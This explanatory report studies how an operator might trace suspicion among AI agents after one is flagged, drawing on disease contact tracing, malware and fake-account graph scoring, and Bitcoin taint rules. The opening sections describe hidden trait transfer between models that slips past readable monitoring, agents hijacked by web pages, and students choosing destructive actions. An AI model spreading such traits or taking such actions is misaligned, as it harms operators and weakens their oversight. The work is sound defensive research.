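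The agents discussed the number 613 openly, and only its link to lions was hidden. A monitor could therefore detect that agents kept praising the number, even if it could not identify why that mattered. The link is also specific to the model. An agent built on another model might repeat the number without any increase in its own preference for lions, and so pass it to a third agent whose preference would increase. Tracing this kind of influence would require following the number through agents that it does not affect.

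### Does hidden spread justify wider suspicion?

Someone could argue from these experiments that the operator should restrict all twenty readers, giving more weight to contact because reading the messages can't rule out hidden influence. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) adds that if hidden traits spread through systems built on AI-generated data, it may be impossible to trace a failure to a single model.

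An unreadable message removes one way of showing that a counterparty is safe, but it doesn't make the counterparty more dangerous. The risk still depends on the transmission probability, which the evidence suggests is low for conversation. In the invented company of 10,000 agents, a flag had a 29% chance of being right. If hidden influence passed through 1% of contacts (an illustrative figure), one flag would add about 0.3 percentage points to a counterparty's 0.5% base rate. A confirmed flag would add about one point.

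The argument also applies to all 10,000 of the company's agents, since any of them could have picked up a hidden trait from its training data or an unlogged file, and reading its messages wouldn't clear it either. A suspicion that no evidence could remove is no reason to watch these twenty more closely than the rest. To single them out, the operator needs some reason to think that their contact with the flagged agent could pass on a trait, such as training on its output.

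A trait that is invisible in the data can still show in behaviour, which is how all these researchers found it. In the weakest of the three training runs by Dang and colleagues, the student chose a destructive action first in 8.8% of tasks. If its choices on different tasks were independent, there would be a 40% chance that the habit didn't appear in ten test tasks, but only a 1% chance that it didn't appear in fifty. Tests like these are a better response to hidden transfer than rereading clean messages, though they work less well for a trait with an unknown trigger, like the French answers.

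Researchers gave the teacher its trait in these laboratory experiments, so the findings don't show how often hidden transfer happens in real deployments. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established its practical relevance there. They note that real training sets are larger and more varied, and may include material openly related to the trait, which could strengthen the transfer. The July incident offers some evidence about conversation, because the influence that investigators traced between OpenAI's agents passed through posts the investigators could read. Those posts explain the sudden turn to Hugging Face without any hidden channel, but they don't rule out hidden influence as well.

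### Which agents the risk singles out

Models trained on a flagged agent's output deserve the most attention, especially if they share its base model. Suppose the company had used the purchasing agent's logs to train a cheaper version of the same model, and now runs 300 agents on it. All 300 could have picked up the same trait without exchanging a message with the purchasing agent. Their shared weights would then be a common cause of any misbehaviour, and that cause would have started with the one flagged agent. Investigators can see this in the contact graph only if it records which agents' logs were used to train which models.

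If a web page hijacked the purchasing agent, only the logs the agent wrote afterwards are suspect. If the fault was in the agent's weights or standing instructions, every log it wrote under them is suspect. The operator can hold the suspect logs back from training until someone has reviewed the flag, without interrupting any agent's work. Rewriting the logs may also help, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling or paraphrasing such data destroys the hidden signal. However, clues in the meaning of the text could remain after paraphrasing.

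Agents that only exchanged messages with the flagged one are a much smaller concern. Those on the same model are worth checking if the conversation kept returning to some odd, irrelevant detail, as it did with the number 613. For those on unrelated models, hidden transfer adds little to the risk from open influence, such as the persuasion that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied and the competitive games in Chang and colleagues' experiments. If nobody has trained any of the twenty readers on the purchasing agent's logs, the risk of hidden transfer gives the operator little reason to change the order in which it checks them.

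## What contact tracing for disease found

For decades, health officials have had to decide which contacts of a sick person to check and how closely. Contact tracing starts from a confirmed case, usually a person with a positive test. Tracers ask whom that person met while infectious, which for COVID-19 usually meant from two days before the first symptoms. They tell those contacts to quarantine, take tests, or both. They release anyone who tests negative enough times or completes a fixed number of days without falling ill. If a contact tests positive, tracers treat that person as a new case and trace their contacts too.

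Tracers don't normally pursue a contact's own contacts until the contact tests positive or falls ill. This rule keeps the group of suspects from growing on suspicion alone, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wanted a similar one for telephone numbers.

### How many contacts catch the disease

The secondary attack rate is the share of contacts who become infected. It is the closest medical equivalent of the transmission probability, although it can include contacts who caught the disease from someone else. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2) Setting-specific Transmission Rates*, a systematic review, pooled measurements for COVID-19 in households and other settings. *SARS-CoV-2 Circulation in the School Setting* pooled 15 studies of schools. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated the rate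 among people warned by the National Health Service (NHS) contact-tracing app in England and Wales.

| Contact with an infected person | Secondary attack rate |
|---|---|
| Same household | 21.1% |
| Warning from the NHS app, late 2020 | 6.0% |
| Social event with family or friends | 5.9% |
| School | 2.5% |
| Low-risk casual contact | 1.2% |

Household contacts were nearly eighteen times as likely to become infected as casual ones, so contact alone is weak evidence of infection. Rates also varied within a setting, with one outbreak in a Jerusalem high school reaching 13.5%. People who never developed symptoms infected their contacts at about one-seventh the rate of people who did.

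Tracers measured these rates among contacts of people who had the disease, but in the invented company of 10,000 agents, only 29% of flags were right. If only 29% of the cases behind the app's warnings had been real, the app's 6.0% rate would have fallen to about 1.7%, plus any infections people caught elsewhere.

### What the NHS app measured

Phones running the app used Bluetooth signals to estimate how close other phones came and for how long. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023), in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, analysed warnings from April 2021 to February 2022. The app divided each encounter into windows of up to 30 minutes and scored each one:

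risk score = closeness × duration × infectiousness.

Encounters within one metre counted fully in the formula. Beyond that, their weight fell with the square of the distance, so an encounter at two metres counted a quarter as much. The formula based infectiousness on when the two people met relative to the infected person's first symptoms. The chance that a window led to a reported infection rose almost exactly in proportion to its score.

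The length of contact mattered most. The chance of a reported infection rose by 1.1 percentage points per hour at first, then more slowly over several days. The median encounter lasted about 40 minutes, but the median encounter that led to infection lasted six hours. Household contacts accounted for 6% of contacts and 41% of infections. People who met on several days accounted for another 14% of contacts and 24% of infections. The other 80% of contacts accounted for about 35% of infections.

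Ferretti and colleagues calculate that tracing only contacts of an hour or more would have kept over 80% of the benefit, even though more than half of the contacts were shorter than that. They also modelled a milder warning for people at intermediate risk, who would take a test instead of quarantining immediately. In their example, this cut the social and economic burden by 30% to 50% with a similar effect on the epidemic. This result comes from a model, but it supports a graduated response over treating every agent that interacted with the flagged one alike.

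Predictions were rough even with data on 7 million contacts. A method that used the duration of contact and the local infection rate ranked an infected contact above an uninfected one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The app could not record whether people met outdoors or were immune, and many infected people never reported a test.

To combine several exposures, Ferretti and colleagues multiplied the chances of escaping each one. If *B* is the risk from everyone else and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the risks from each window, then

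chance of escaping infection = (1 − *B*)(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

An operator could use the same formula for an agent that read several messages, but only if each message had an independent chance of passing on the fault. If the agent has already rejected a message, ten copies of it may add almost no risk. The risk may be higher than the formula predicts when ten different agents make the same case, because agents tend to follow a majority.

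Wymant and colleagues estimated how many infections the app prevented in its first three months, when it sent about 1.7 million warnings and 1.9 million cases occurred. One estimate, 284,000 cases, came from a model that assumed quarantine was 61% effective at preventing spread. The other, 594,000, came from comparing neighbouring areas that had similar case numbers before the launch but different levels of app use. By these estimates, the app prevented one case for every three to six warnings, although about 94% of the people it warned reported no infection. Neither estimate comes from an experiment, and people in areas with higher app use may have been more careful in other ways.

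### When England lost its tracing records

In late September 2020, a spreadsheet reached its maximum size, and 15,841 positive tests failed to reach England's contact tracing system on time. The people who had tested positive still received their results, but tracers reached them and their contacts late. *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021) treated the accident as a natural experiment, because by chance it affected some areas much more than others. Those areas later had more infections and deaths. Compared with initially missed cases, properly traced cases led to 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths over six weeks. Fetzer and Graeber estimated that the error caused more than 125,000 extra infections, or about eight for every delayed case.

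Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, studied the same accident and found a much smaller effect. They followed individual people instead of comparing areas, and matched the late cases with 43,742 others from the same days. Tracing took six days for the late group and three for the rest. In the late group, contacts who fell ill infected 7.9% of the people they met outside their households, compared with 5.9% in the other group. Findlater and colleagues found no clear difference in hospital admissions or deaths among those people, and concluded that the delay had a "limited impact".

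The two methods have different weaknesses. Totals for a whole area include infections among people whom nobody named to a tracer, but other differences between areas can distort them. Individual records show who probably infected whom, but they leave out strangers, and tracers had finished their work with only 51% to 58% of the original cases' contacts. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases* (Nunns, Febrey and colleagues, 2026) rated Fetzer and Graeber's study as moderate in quality and Findlater and colleagues' as weak. Across 55 studies of several diseases, it found "inconsistent evidence" that tracing works. Only two studies had measured tracing's unintended consequences, so there is even less evidence about any harm to the people traced. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* also rated the evidence on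 tracing inconclusive, and 12 of the 13 studies it assessed were models.

Fetzer and Graeber considered a randomised trial of contact tracing infeasible, but an operator of AI agents could run one. The operator could choose at random which minor flags lead to a check of the agents that interacted with the flagged one, then compare how much misbehaviour follows with and without the check.

### Testing contacts instead of isolating them

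In spring 2021, English schools sent the contacts of an infected pupil or teacher home for ten days. In *Daily testing for contacts of individuals with SARS-CoV-2 infection*, Young, Eyre and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 201 schools either to continue this policy or to let contacts stay in school as long as they tested negative on a rapid nasal test each school day for a week.

After adjustment for local conditions, confirmed infections with symptoms were 0.96 times as common in the testing schools as in the others (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.22). Young and colleagues had decided before the trial to accept testing if the results ruled out a 50% increase, which they did. About 2% of contacts caught the disease, so the old policy kept roughly 49 uninfected people at home for each infected one.

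The rapid test caught 32 of the 60 infections that a more sensitive laboratory test (PCR) found, a sensitivity of 53%, and gave a false alarm for only 2 of 3,166 uninfected people. Among a thousand contacts with 20 infections, it would catch about 11 and raise less than one false alarm, so about 94% of its positives would be right. In a group of the same makeup, the invented company's monitor, with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, would catch 16 of 20 bad agents and raise about ten false alarms, so only 62% of its flags would be right. The rapid test is therefore a safer trigger for another round of tracing, even though it misses a larger share of cases.

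The infections the test missed also did less harm than their number suggests, because they tended to involve less virus, which makes them less likely to spread, and because contacts took the test several times. A monitor could easily do the opposite and miss the more dangerous cases, because agents that are good at hiding what they do may also be among the most dangerous.

The trial took place when infection was fairly uncommon, and only 42% of contacts in the testing schools took part. The rest had to isolate. An estimate for those who took part also showed no increase, but with a wider margin of error. For the purchasing agent's twenty readers, the equivalent policy would let most of them keep working while the operator checked their actions more often. This policy suits the reader that noted a delivery date better than the one that can approve payments, because missing a single problem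 with the second could be expensive.

### Tracing back to the source

Forward tracing looks for people a case may have infected. Backward tracing looks for the person who infected the case, and then for others that person infected. *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (Kojaku, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2020) showed why backward tracing tends to find people who have spread the disease widely.

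Let *p*ₖ be the share of people who have *k* contacts. A person picked at random has *k* contacts with probability *p*ₖ. A person reached by following a random contact has *k* contacts with probability proportional to *kp*ₖ, because someone with many contacts appears on many people's lists. If a tracer goes from a case back to its source, the probability that the source has *k* contacts is proportional to *k*(*k* − 1)*p*ₖ, because someone with many contacts is more likely to catch the disease and is also likely to have infected more of the people a tracer might start from.

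Suppose 90 people have five contacts each and ten people have 50 each. The chance of reaching one of those ten is 10% by picking a person at random, 53% by following a contact, and 93% by tracing an infection back to its source. By the same formula, a scheduling agent with 200 contacts is about a hundred times as likely to be the source of a fault as an agent with 20, assuming that faults pass equally easily through all contacts.

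Tracers often don't know who infected whom. Kojaku and colleagues therefore suggest isolating the people who appear most often on the contact lists of different cases. They simulated this with phone records of meetings among 567 university students. Isolating cases alone lowered the peak of the outbreak by about 15%, and adding tracing lowered it by about 50%.

In *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing*, Juul and Strogatz (2022) found a flaw in this kind of simulation. Kojaku and colleagues ran each epidemic to its end and then removed everyone whose infection traced back to an isolated person. In a real epidemic, many of those people would have caught the disease from somebody else. When Juul and Strogatz simulated tracing and infection at the same time, each isolation prevented one or two infections, compared with about 20 in the earlier estimates. Backward tracing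 did better when people were equally infectious throughout their illness, and forward tracing did better when infectiousness followed the pattern of COVID-19. In both cases, the direction of tracing changed the total number of infections by less than 2%.

Juul and Strogatz also tested releasing uninfected people from quarantine after four days. Isolating only confirmed cases then prevented 1.72 infections per isolation, compared with 1.54 when contacts were isolated too. An operator could make the same mistake by assuming that pausing one agent protected every agent downstream of it. Chidichimo's replays showed how often other messages would have produced the same violation anyway.

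Field evidence on backward tracing is mixed. *Empirical evidence on the efficiency of backward contact tracing in COVID-19* (Raymenants, Geenen and colleagues, 2022) reports that asking people in Belgium about their contacts over five more days than usual led to 42% more cases being found, though later. A pilot in Rotterdam showed no added value. *Letter to the editor* (Fraser, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) objects that the pilot took place during a near-total lockdown, when health officials already knew of more than half of the possible sources.

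An operator with good logs has an advantage here, because the logs record who sent each message. The operator can use the same method to trace the purchasing agent's hijacking back to the web page that caused it, and then find the page's other readers.

### How early tracers have to act

Isolation can only prevent infections that have not happened yet. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, turned this into a condition for stopping an outbreak. Let *R*₀ be the number of people whom each case infects, on average, when nobody has taken any measures. Let *θ* be the share of those infections that occur before symptoms or come from people who never have any. If officials isolate a share *ε* of cases as soon as symptoms appear, each case infects

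*R* = *R*₀(1 − *ε* + *εθ*)

people on average, and the outbreak shrinks if *R* is below 1. With perfect isolation, this means *θ* < 1/*R*₀, so each case must infect fewer than one person before showing symptoms.

For the SARS virus of 2003, *R*₀ was about 2 to 4 and *θ* was below 11%, so isolating sick people effectively was enough. Smallpox spreads more easily, and controlling it would also require tracing. For pandemic influenza, *θ* was between 30% and 50%, and Fraser and colleagues expected control to be difficult even with 90% effective isolation and tracing. For HIV, *θ* was over 80%, and neither isolation nor tracing would have done much to slow its early spread. Delays in isolating sick people make every disease harder to control, because the infections they cause while waiting also count towards *θ*.

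For agents, a flag is the equivalent of symptoms. In the invented company, each misbehaving agent causes two others to misbehave, and the monitor flags 80% of misbehaving agents. Pausing flagged agents would stop the spread only if they did less than 37.5% of their spreading before the pause. If contact passed on the fault 55% of the time, as it did for the most infectious later carriers in Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests, each misbehaving agent would cause 11 others to misbehave. Even if flagged agents were paused instantly, there would still be 2.2 new misbehaving agents for each existing one, because of the 20% that the monitor misses. To stop the spread, the operator would also have to act on unflagged agents that had interacted with flagged ones, or close the channel between agents.

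Fraser and colleagues give an outbreak's doubling time as roughly ln 2 × *T*/(*R*₀ − 1), where *T* is the average time between one infection and the next. If each faulty agent passed its fault to two others, taking ten minutes on average, the number of faulty agents would double about every seven minutes. One faulty agent could become 10,000 in about an hour and a half, although growth would slow as fewer unaffected agents remained. After the third alert in July 2026, OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test runs. When faults spread this quickly, only an automatic response, such as holding a flagged agent's outgoing messages, is fast enough. People can then decide which agents to release.

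### Where agents differ from patients

The clearest advantage AI operators have over disease contact tracers is better contact records. The NHS app found 4.4 contacts per case and manual tracers found 1.8, partly because people forget contacts, don't know them or hide them. An agent's log can show each message, its direction and its time, although OpenAI's agents also used channels not meant for messages.

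Operators can also enforce a quarantine by cutting off an agent completely, whereas in UK surveys the share of people who said they had followed quarantine rules ranged from 11% to over 80%. An operator can instead restore the agent from a copy saved before the contact. This removes whatever the agent picked up, without anyone having to work out whether it was affected, but it also loses the work done since the copy was saved. It won't help if the fault was in the agent's weights or standing instructions all along. An operator can also test fifty copies of one agent at once, whereas Young and colleagues had to test each pupil over several days. But a copy made after the contact inherits anything harmful in the agent's memory.

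The comparison is weakest for testing. COVID-19 had PCR, a separate and more sensitive test that let researchers measure how much the rapid test missed. Misalignment has no equivalent test. A monitor checks what an agent does in particular situations, and the agent may behave well under test and badly elsewhere. Researchers can test a monitor on cases where they already know the answer, such as the 52 overstepping actions in Anthropic's sample, but those may not resemble the cases it misses in use. Hijacking is the most like an infection that can be tested for, because an operator can search an agent's memory for the hostile text if its wording hasn't changed.

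There is also no known period after which a counterparty is safe. Tracers could release a contact after ten days because an infection would normally have become apparent or passed by then. The notes that Das and colleagues studied often kept their effect through many unrelated sessions, so a week without problems doesn't show that an agent is safe if it saved something from the flagged one.

Finding no contact is also weaker evidence for agents than for people. No one can catch COVID-19 without exposure to the virus, so finding no contact is good evidence that a person is uninfected. But an agent can start misbehaving without any contact, either on its own or because of a cause it shares with the flagged agent.

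## How fraud and malware analysts spread suspicion over a network

Contact tracers follow one case at a time, but antivirus companies, social networks and money-laundering investigators have millions of files, accounts or payments to judge, so they use software that scores all of them together. Each item's score depends partly on the scores of its neighbours in the network, so suspicion can fade with distance instead of stopping at a fixed number of hops. Two common scoring methods are random walk with restart and belief propagation. A network of four agents is enough to show how they work and where they go wrong.

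Suppose the purchasing agent has exchanged messages with a payments agent and a scheduling agent. Those two have also dealt with each other, and the scheduling agent has dealt with a reporting agent.

### Random walk with restart

Imagine a walker that starts at the flagged purchasing agent. At each step, it has a 50% chance of jumping back there. Otherwise, it follows one of the current agent's links at random. An agent's suspicion score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Heterophily* (2014) gives the general formula, which amounts to

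**f** = (1 − *α*)**u** + *α***Wf**.

Here **f** lists the scores, **u** shows where the walk restarts, *α* is the chance of following a link (½ in this example), and **W** divides each agent's score equally among its links.

After one step, the payments and scheduling agents each have a score of 25%. At the second step, the scheduling agent passes on half of its score, and a third of that half goes to the reporting agent, giving it 4.2%. With further steps, the scores soon almost stop changing.

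| Agent | Links | After one step | After two steps | Final score | Final score ÷ links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing (flagged) | 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 57.9% | 29.0% |
| Payments | 2 | 25% | 16.7% | 17.9% | 9.0% |
| Scheduling | 3 | 25% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 6.9% |
| Reporting | 1 | 0% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 3.4% |

The reporting agent scores lowest because it is two hops from the flagged agent. The scheduling and payments agents are both one hop away, but the scheduling agent scores higher because it has an extra link along which the walker can return. That link leads to an agent nobody suspects, so it is a poor reason to suspect the scheduling agent more. Dividing each agent's score by its number of links puts the payments agent above the scheduling agent. Without restarts, the walker would eventually spend 37.5% of its time at the scheduling agent wherever it started, and the score would measure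 only how many links each agent has.

A walk from a flagged agent can only add suspicion. To use evidence that an agent is sound, an analyst can run a second walk from that agent and compare the scores. If a reviewer has cleared the reporting agent, a walk from it gives the scheduling agent a trust score of 31.0%, which is higher than its suspicion score. The payments agent gets only 6.9%, well below its suspicion score. These scores rank agents but are not probabilities of misbehaviour.

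### Belief propagation

Belief propagation does estimate probabilities. Each node starts with a probability of being bad, and a table for each link states how well each combination of good and bad neighbours fits together. The nodes then repeatedly pass numbers, confusingly called messages, to their neighbours. Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Polonium*, used this method to find malicious files for the antivirus company Symantec. The message from node *i* to node *j* is

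*m*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ) = Σ *φ*(*x*ᵢ) *ψ*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) ∏ *m*ₖᵢ(*x*ᵢ),

where *x* is a node's state (good or bad), *φ* is its starting probability and *ψ* comes from the link's table. The sum covers both states of *i*, and the product covers all of *i*'s neighbours except *j*. Leaving out *j* stops *i* from handing *j*'s own evidence straight back to it. A node's final probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by all the messages it receives.

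This example uses the same four agents but leaves out the link between payments and scheduling for now. A reviewer is 90% sure that the purchasing agent misbehaved. The other three start at 50%, and linked agents are in the same state 80% of the time. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple, but a realistic base rate would give much lower results. The payments and scheduling agents each have a 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% probability of having misbehaved. The reporting agent's probability is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 64%.

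Conflicting evidence can cancel out. If the reviewer is also 90% sure that the reporting agent is sound, the scheduling agent's probability of being bad returns to exactly 50%, and the purchasing agent's falls from 90% to 83%. Extra links to bad neighbours raise the probability. An agent with two neighbours that are each 90% likely to be bad would be 89% likely to be bad itself, provided the two are independent evidence.

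Restoring the link between the payments and scheduling agents creates a loop. Suspicion of the purchasing agent can now pass to the payments agent, then to the scheduling agent and back to the purchasing agent, where the calculation counts it as new evidence.

| Agent | Without the loop | With the loop, correct answer | With the loop, belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 90% | 90% | 95% |
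| Payments | 74% | 82% | 86% |
| Scheduling | 74% | 82% | 86% |
| Reporting | 64% | 69% | 71% |

The correct answers come from adding up all sixteen combinations of good and bad agents, which is impossible for a large network. Part of the increase for the payments and scheduling agents is legitimate, because the new link gives influence a second route. But the purchasing agent's rise from 90% to 95% is entirely double counting, since the reviewer has learned nothing new about any of the agents. A random walk also goes round loops, but its scores always add up to 100%, so a loop can only move suspicion from one agent to another.

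### Malicious files

Chau and colleagues built a network linking 48 million computers to the 903 million files found on them. They assumed that bad files tend to appear on computers with a poor reputation, which Symantec calculated from how each computer behaved and how people used it. They made each link weak, with a weight of 0.501 if the computer and file were both good or both bad, and 0.499 if they differed. One certainly bad computer would therefore raise a file's odds of being malicious by only 0.4%, but a thousand would multiply the odds by about 55.

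Among files found on at least four computers, Polonium detected 87.1% of the malicious ones with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, about 47% of its flags would be right if 1% of files were malicious, and about 91% if 10% were. Symantec had other tools to correct Polonium's mistakes. In live use, Polonium raised the detection rate of the company's existing methods by ten percentage points.

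The first round had already detected 84.9%, and six more rounds added only 2.2 percentage points. Most of the useful information came from direct neighbours, as in the invented company of 10,000 agents, where a second hop added little risk. Longer chains would have reached almost everything, because 99.77% of the files and computers formed a single connected group. Common system files and popular programs linked nearly all the computers, much as a shared notice board would link nearly all of a company's agents.

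Standard belief propagation also passes suspicion from files back to computers. When Chau and colleagues tried this, the computers' scores changed too much and pulled the files' scores with them, which they called an "undesirable chain reaction". They instead used the files' scores in the formula for each computer's reputation, where other evidence about the computer could balance them. With this change, the results improved with each round.

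Polonium did badly on files with few links. It detected only 48% of malicious files found on two or three computers, a rate too low to be useful. About 850 million of the files had appeared on just one computer. For such files, *Large Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* describes a detector that ignores links and examines the file itself. It caught 92% of the malicious files in its test, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%.

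Better links can make detection much more accurate. *Guilt by Association* describes Aesop, a later system that links files by how often they appear on the same computers. It detected 99.61% of malicious files with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, so if only one file in a hundred were malicious, 99% of the files it flagged would be malicious. The two systems were tested on different files, so the choice of links may not explain the whole improvement.

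### Fake accounts

Social networks have the opposite difficulty, because attackers choose their own links. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, introduces SybilRank, which assumes that fake accounts can easily befriend each other but persuade few real people to accept them. The system starts random walks from accounts known to be real, so its scores measure trust. Because the walks stop early, little trust crosses the few links from real accounts to fake ones. SybilRank then divides each account's score by its number of friends, as in the last column of the four-agent table.

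Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked lowest were fake, versus about 5% of the accounts users had reported. For comparison, Facebook estimated in 2014 that up to 1.2% of its monthly users were fake or otherwise undesirable accounts.

SybilRank's assumption is less reliable when fake accounts can get real friends cheaply. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) reports that attackers could buy connections to 1,000 users for $26 or less. The system it describes first predicts which real users are likely to accept fake friends, then gives those users' links less weight. The prediction relies on the real users' own profiles and activity, which attackers do not control. On Tuenti, 95% of the 20,000 accounts it ranked lowest were fake, compared with 43% for SybilRank. SybilRank's earlier 90% came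 from different data, so the drop to 43% does not by itself show that attackers had learned to evade it.

A refused connection can also be informative. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a Facebook system that uses data on how people respond to an account's friend requests, since they respond differently to fake and real accounts. The system works well on new accounts that have sent only a few requests. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to record whether a counterparty followed the flagged agent's instruction, ignored it or objected, because the contact graph shows the same link in all three cases.

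### Money laundering

Criminals who launder money need honest counterparties, such as currency exchanges, so a criminal contact is weaker evidence against a party to a payment. Researchers have studied this mainly with data from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency. In *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) released Elliptic's records of 203,769 Bitcoin transactions. Elliptic had labelled 2% of them illicit and 21% licit. Links between transactions show where the money went next.

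Weber and colleagues compared graph networks, which learn how to combine information from neighbours, with plain classifiers. The best plain classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They trained the detectors on earlier transactions and tested them on later ones, where about 6.5% of labelled transactions were illicit. The false-positive rates below are calculated using that share. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one score, where 1 is perfect.

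| Detector | Sensitivity | Precision | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, transaction's own features | 61.1% | 80.3% | 1.0% | 0.694 |
| Random forest, with neighbours' features added | 67.0% | 95.6% | 0.2% | 0.788 |
| Graph network | 51.2% | 81.2% | 0.8% | 0.628 |
| Graph network with direct access to own features | 62.3% | 81.2% | 1.0% | 0.705 |

Adding a few facts about each transaction's neighbours cut the random forest's false alarms by about four-fifths. But the graph networks, which relied more heavily on links, did worse than this forest.

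*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) found a similar gap in a re-test. With all later transactions kept out of training, a random forest got an F1 of 0.821 and the best graph network got 0.689. In another experiment, a graph network did better with randomly shuffled links (0.380) than with the real ones (0.290). Maganti argues that averaging over neighbours makes illicit transactions look licit, because they have many licit neighbours. However, the real-link score in that experiment was far below the 0.689 in the main test, where the graph network also beat a similar network that ignored links (0.549). Links seem to have harmed a badly trained detector and helped a better one, though not enough to match the random forest.

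All the detectors Maganti followed over time nearly stopped working late in the data, after a dark market closed. The share of illicit transactions fell from 11.1% to 1.8% in one step, and Maganti attributes the failure to this drop. But by the last period the share was back up to 11.8%, and one graph network still caught only 4% of illicit transactions, so the criminals' behaviour had probably changed as well.

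The data have a more serious flaw that affects both kinds of detector. In *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026) worked out how Elliptic had calculated most of its features. Many that were supposed to describe a single transaction summarised the whole history of the Bitcoin addresses involved, up to a date after the test period. The same addresses also appeared in the training and test data, so a detector could score well by recognising addresses from illicit transactions it had been trained on.

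In *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026) measured the effect of a similar flaw in a related dataset of 265,352 addresses, 5.4% of them illicit. A random forest's F1 fell from 0.846 to 0.291 when it classified addresses that first appeared after its training period, using only information available at the time. In that test, it caught 23% of illicit addresses, and 41% of the addresses it flagged were illicit. A much simpler classifier did about as well. Liang and colleagues also describe work by Khaleghpour and McKinney on the original data, in which link-based features computed without later information were nearly useless on their own and added nothing to the other features.

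Operators could make the same mistake when they test a contact-based detector on a past incident. For example, the 58% participation rate among users of OpenAI's message board includes agents that reached the board after the July attack had begun. A fair test would use only contacts recorded before the operator had to decide.

### When offenders avoid each other

The usual versions of both scoring methods assume that linked nodes tend to be in the same state, as does Zhou and colleagues' "guilt-by-association principle" for AI agents. Analysts can remove this assumption from belief propagation by changing the link table. Suppose linked nodes are in the same state only 20% of the time, because offenders deal mostly with honest targets. If a node is 90% likely to be bad, its counterparty's chance of being bad then falls from 50% to 26%. A node two hops away has a 64% chance, so suspicion falls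 on others who deal with the likely victim rather than on the victim.

Real networks contain both patterns. Chau and colleagues mention NetProbe, an earlier system for finding fraud on eBay. It divided users into honest people, fraudsters and accomplices so that each kind of pair could have its own pattern. A hijacked purchasing agent may likewise deal with both targets it deceived and helpers that follow the same instructions, but only the helpers are likely to misbehave in the same way.

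### Tracing tainted coins

Investigators who trace stolen Bitcoin have to decide how far the theft taints later payments. *Making Bitcoin Legal* compares three rules for a payment that combines three stolen coins with seven good ones. The "poison" rule counts all ten coins as stolen, while the "haircut" rule counts each as 30% stolen. Under the third rule, "first in, first out", the first coins to enter an account are treated as the first to leave it. This rule comes from Clayton's case of 1816, in which an English court had to match deposits with withdrawals at a failed bank.

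An invented example shows how much each rule marks. A wallet receives the three stolen coins and then the seven good ones. It pays two coins to one wallet, then three to a second, then five to a third. Each of those three wallets then receives as many good coins as it already has and splits its total equally between two new wallets.

| Rule | First three wallets marked | Next six wallets marked | Coins marked at the end |
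|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 3 | 6 | All 20 |
| Haircut | 3 | 6 | All 20, each as 15% stolen |
| First in, first out | 2 | 2 | 3 |

According to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, the poison rule eventually blacklists millions of addresses in the real Bitcoin network, and the haircut rule spreads the taint too thinly to be useful. *Bitcoin Redux* (Anderson, Shumailov and colleagues, 2018) found the first-in, first-out rule much more efficient. But that rule's precision comes from a legal convention. Once the coins are mixed, no physical fact determines which ones were stolen, so no test could show that the rule had picked the right ones.

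The poison rule resembles escalating for every agent in contact with a flagged one, and the haircut rule resembles a random walk. Neither the haircut rule nor first in, first out suits harmful instructions, because both keep the total amount of taint fixed. Spending stolen coins doesn't create more of them, but if twenty agents read a bad instruction, there may be twenty full copies of it. The poison rule may therefore be more accurate for text that spreads itself.

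The order of events still matters. Coins that left a wallet before the stolen ones arrived are clean, and so are messages that an agent sent before an attacker hijacked it.

### When everything depends on everything

Computer forensics has a problem much like the poison rule. To investigate an alert, analysts use logs to build a dependency graph, which records the programs each program started and the files it read or wrote. They follow the links back to find the cause and forward to find the damage. Programs that run for days make this difficult. If a program read 1,000 files and then wrote 1,000 others, the log does not show which inputs affected which outputs, so there are a million possible dependencies. One bad input makes everything the program wrote afterwards suspect, along with every program that read any of it. Analysts call this dependency explosion. A long-running agent with persistent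 memory poses the same problem, because anything it has read might have influenced anything it does later.

*NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) reduced the problem by ranking events by rarity. It scores each event in an alert's dependency graph by how often similar events have happened in the company before, then spreads these scores along the links and adds them up. A chain of unusual steps therefore stands out even if no single step looks alarming. Routine links contribute little and can drop out of the graph.

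*NODOZE* reports a test on 364 alerts at NEC Labs America, in which true alerts consistently ranked above false ones. Hassan and colleagues estimated that a cut-off score would remove 84% of false alarms (86% in another version of the abstract) and save analysts more than 90 hours a week. The graphs NODOZE produced were about a hundred times smaller than those from standard tools.

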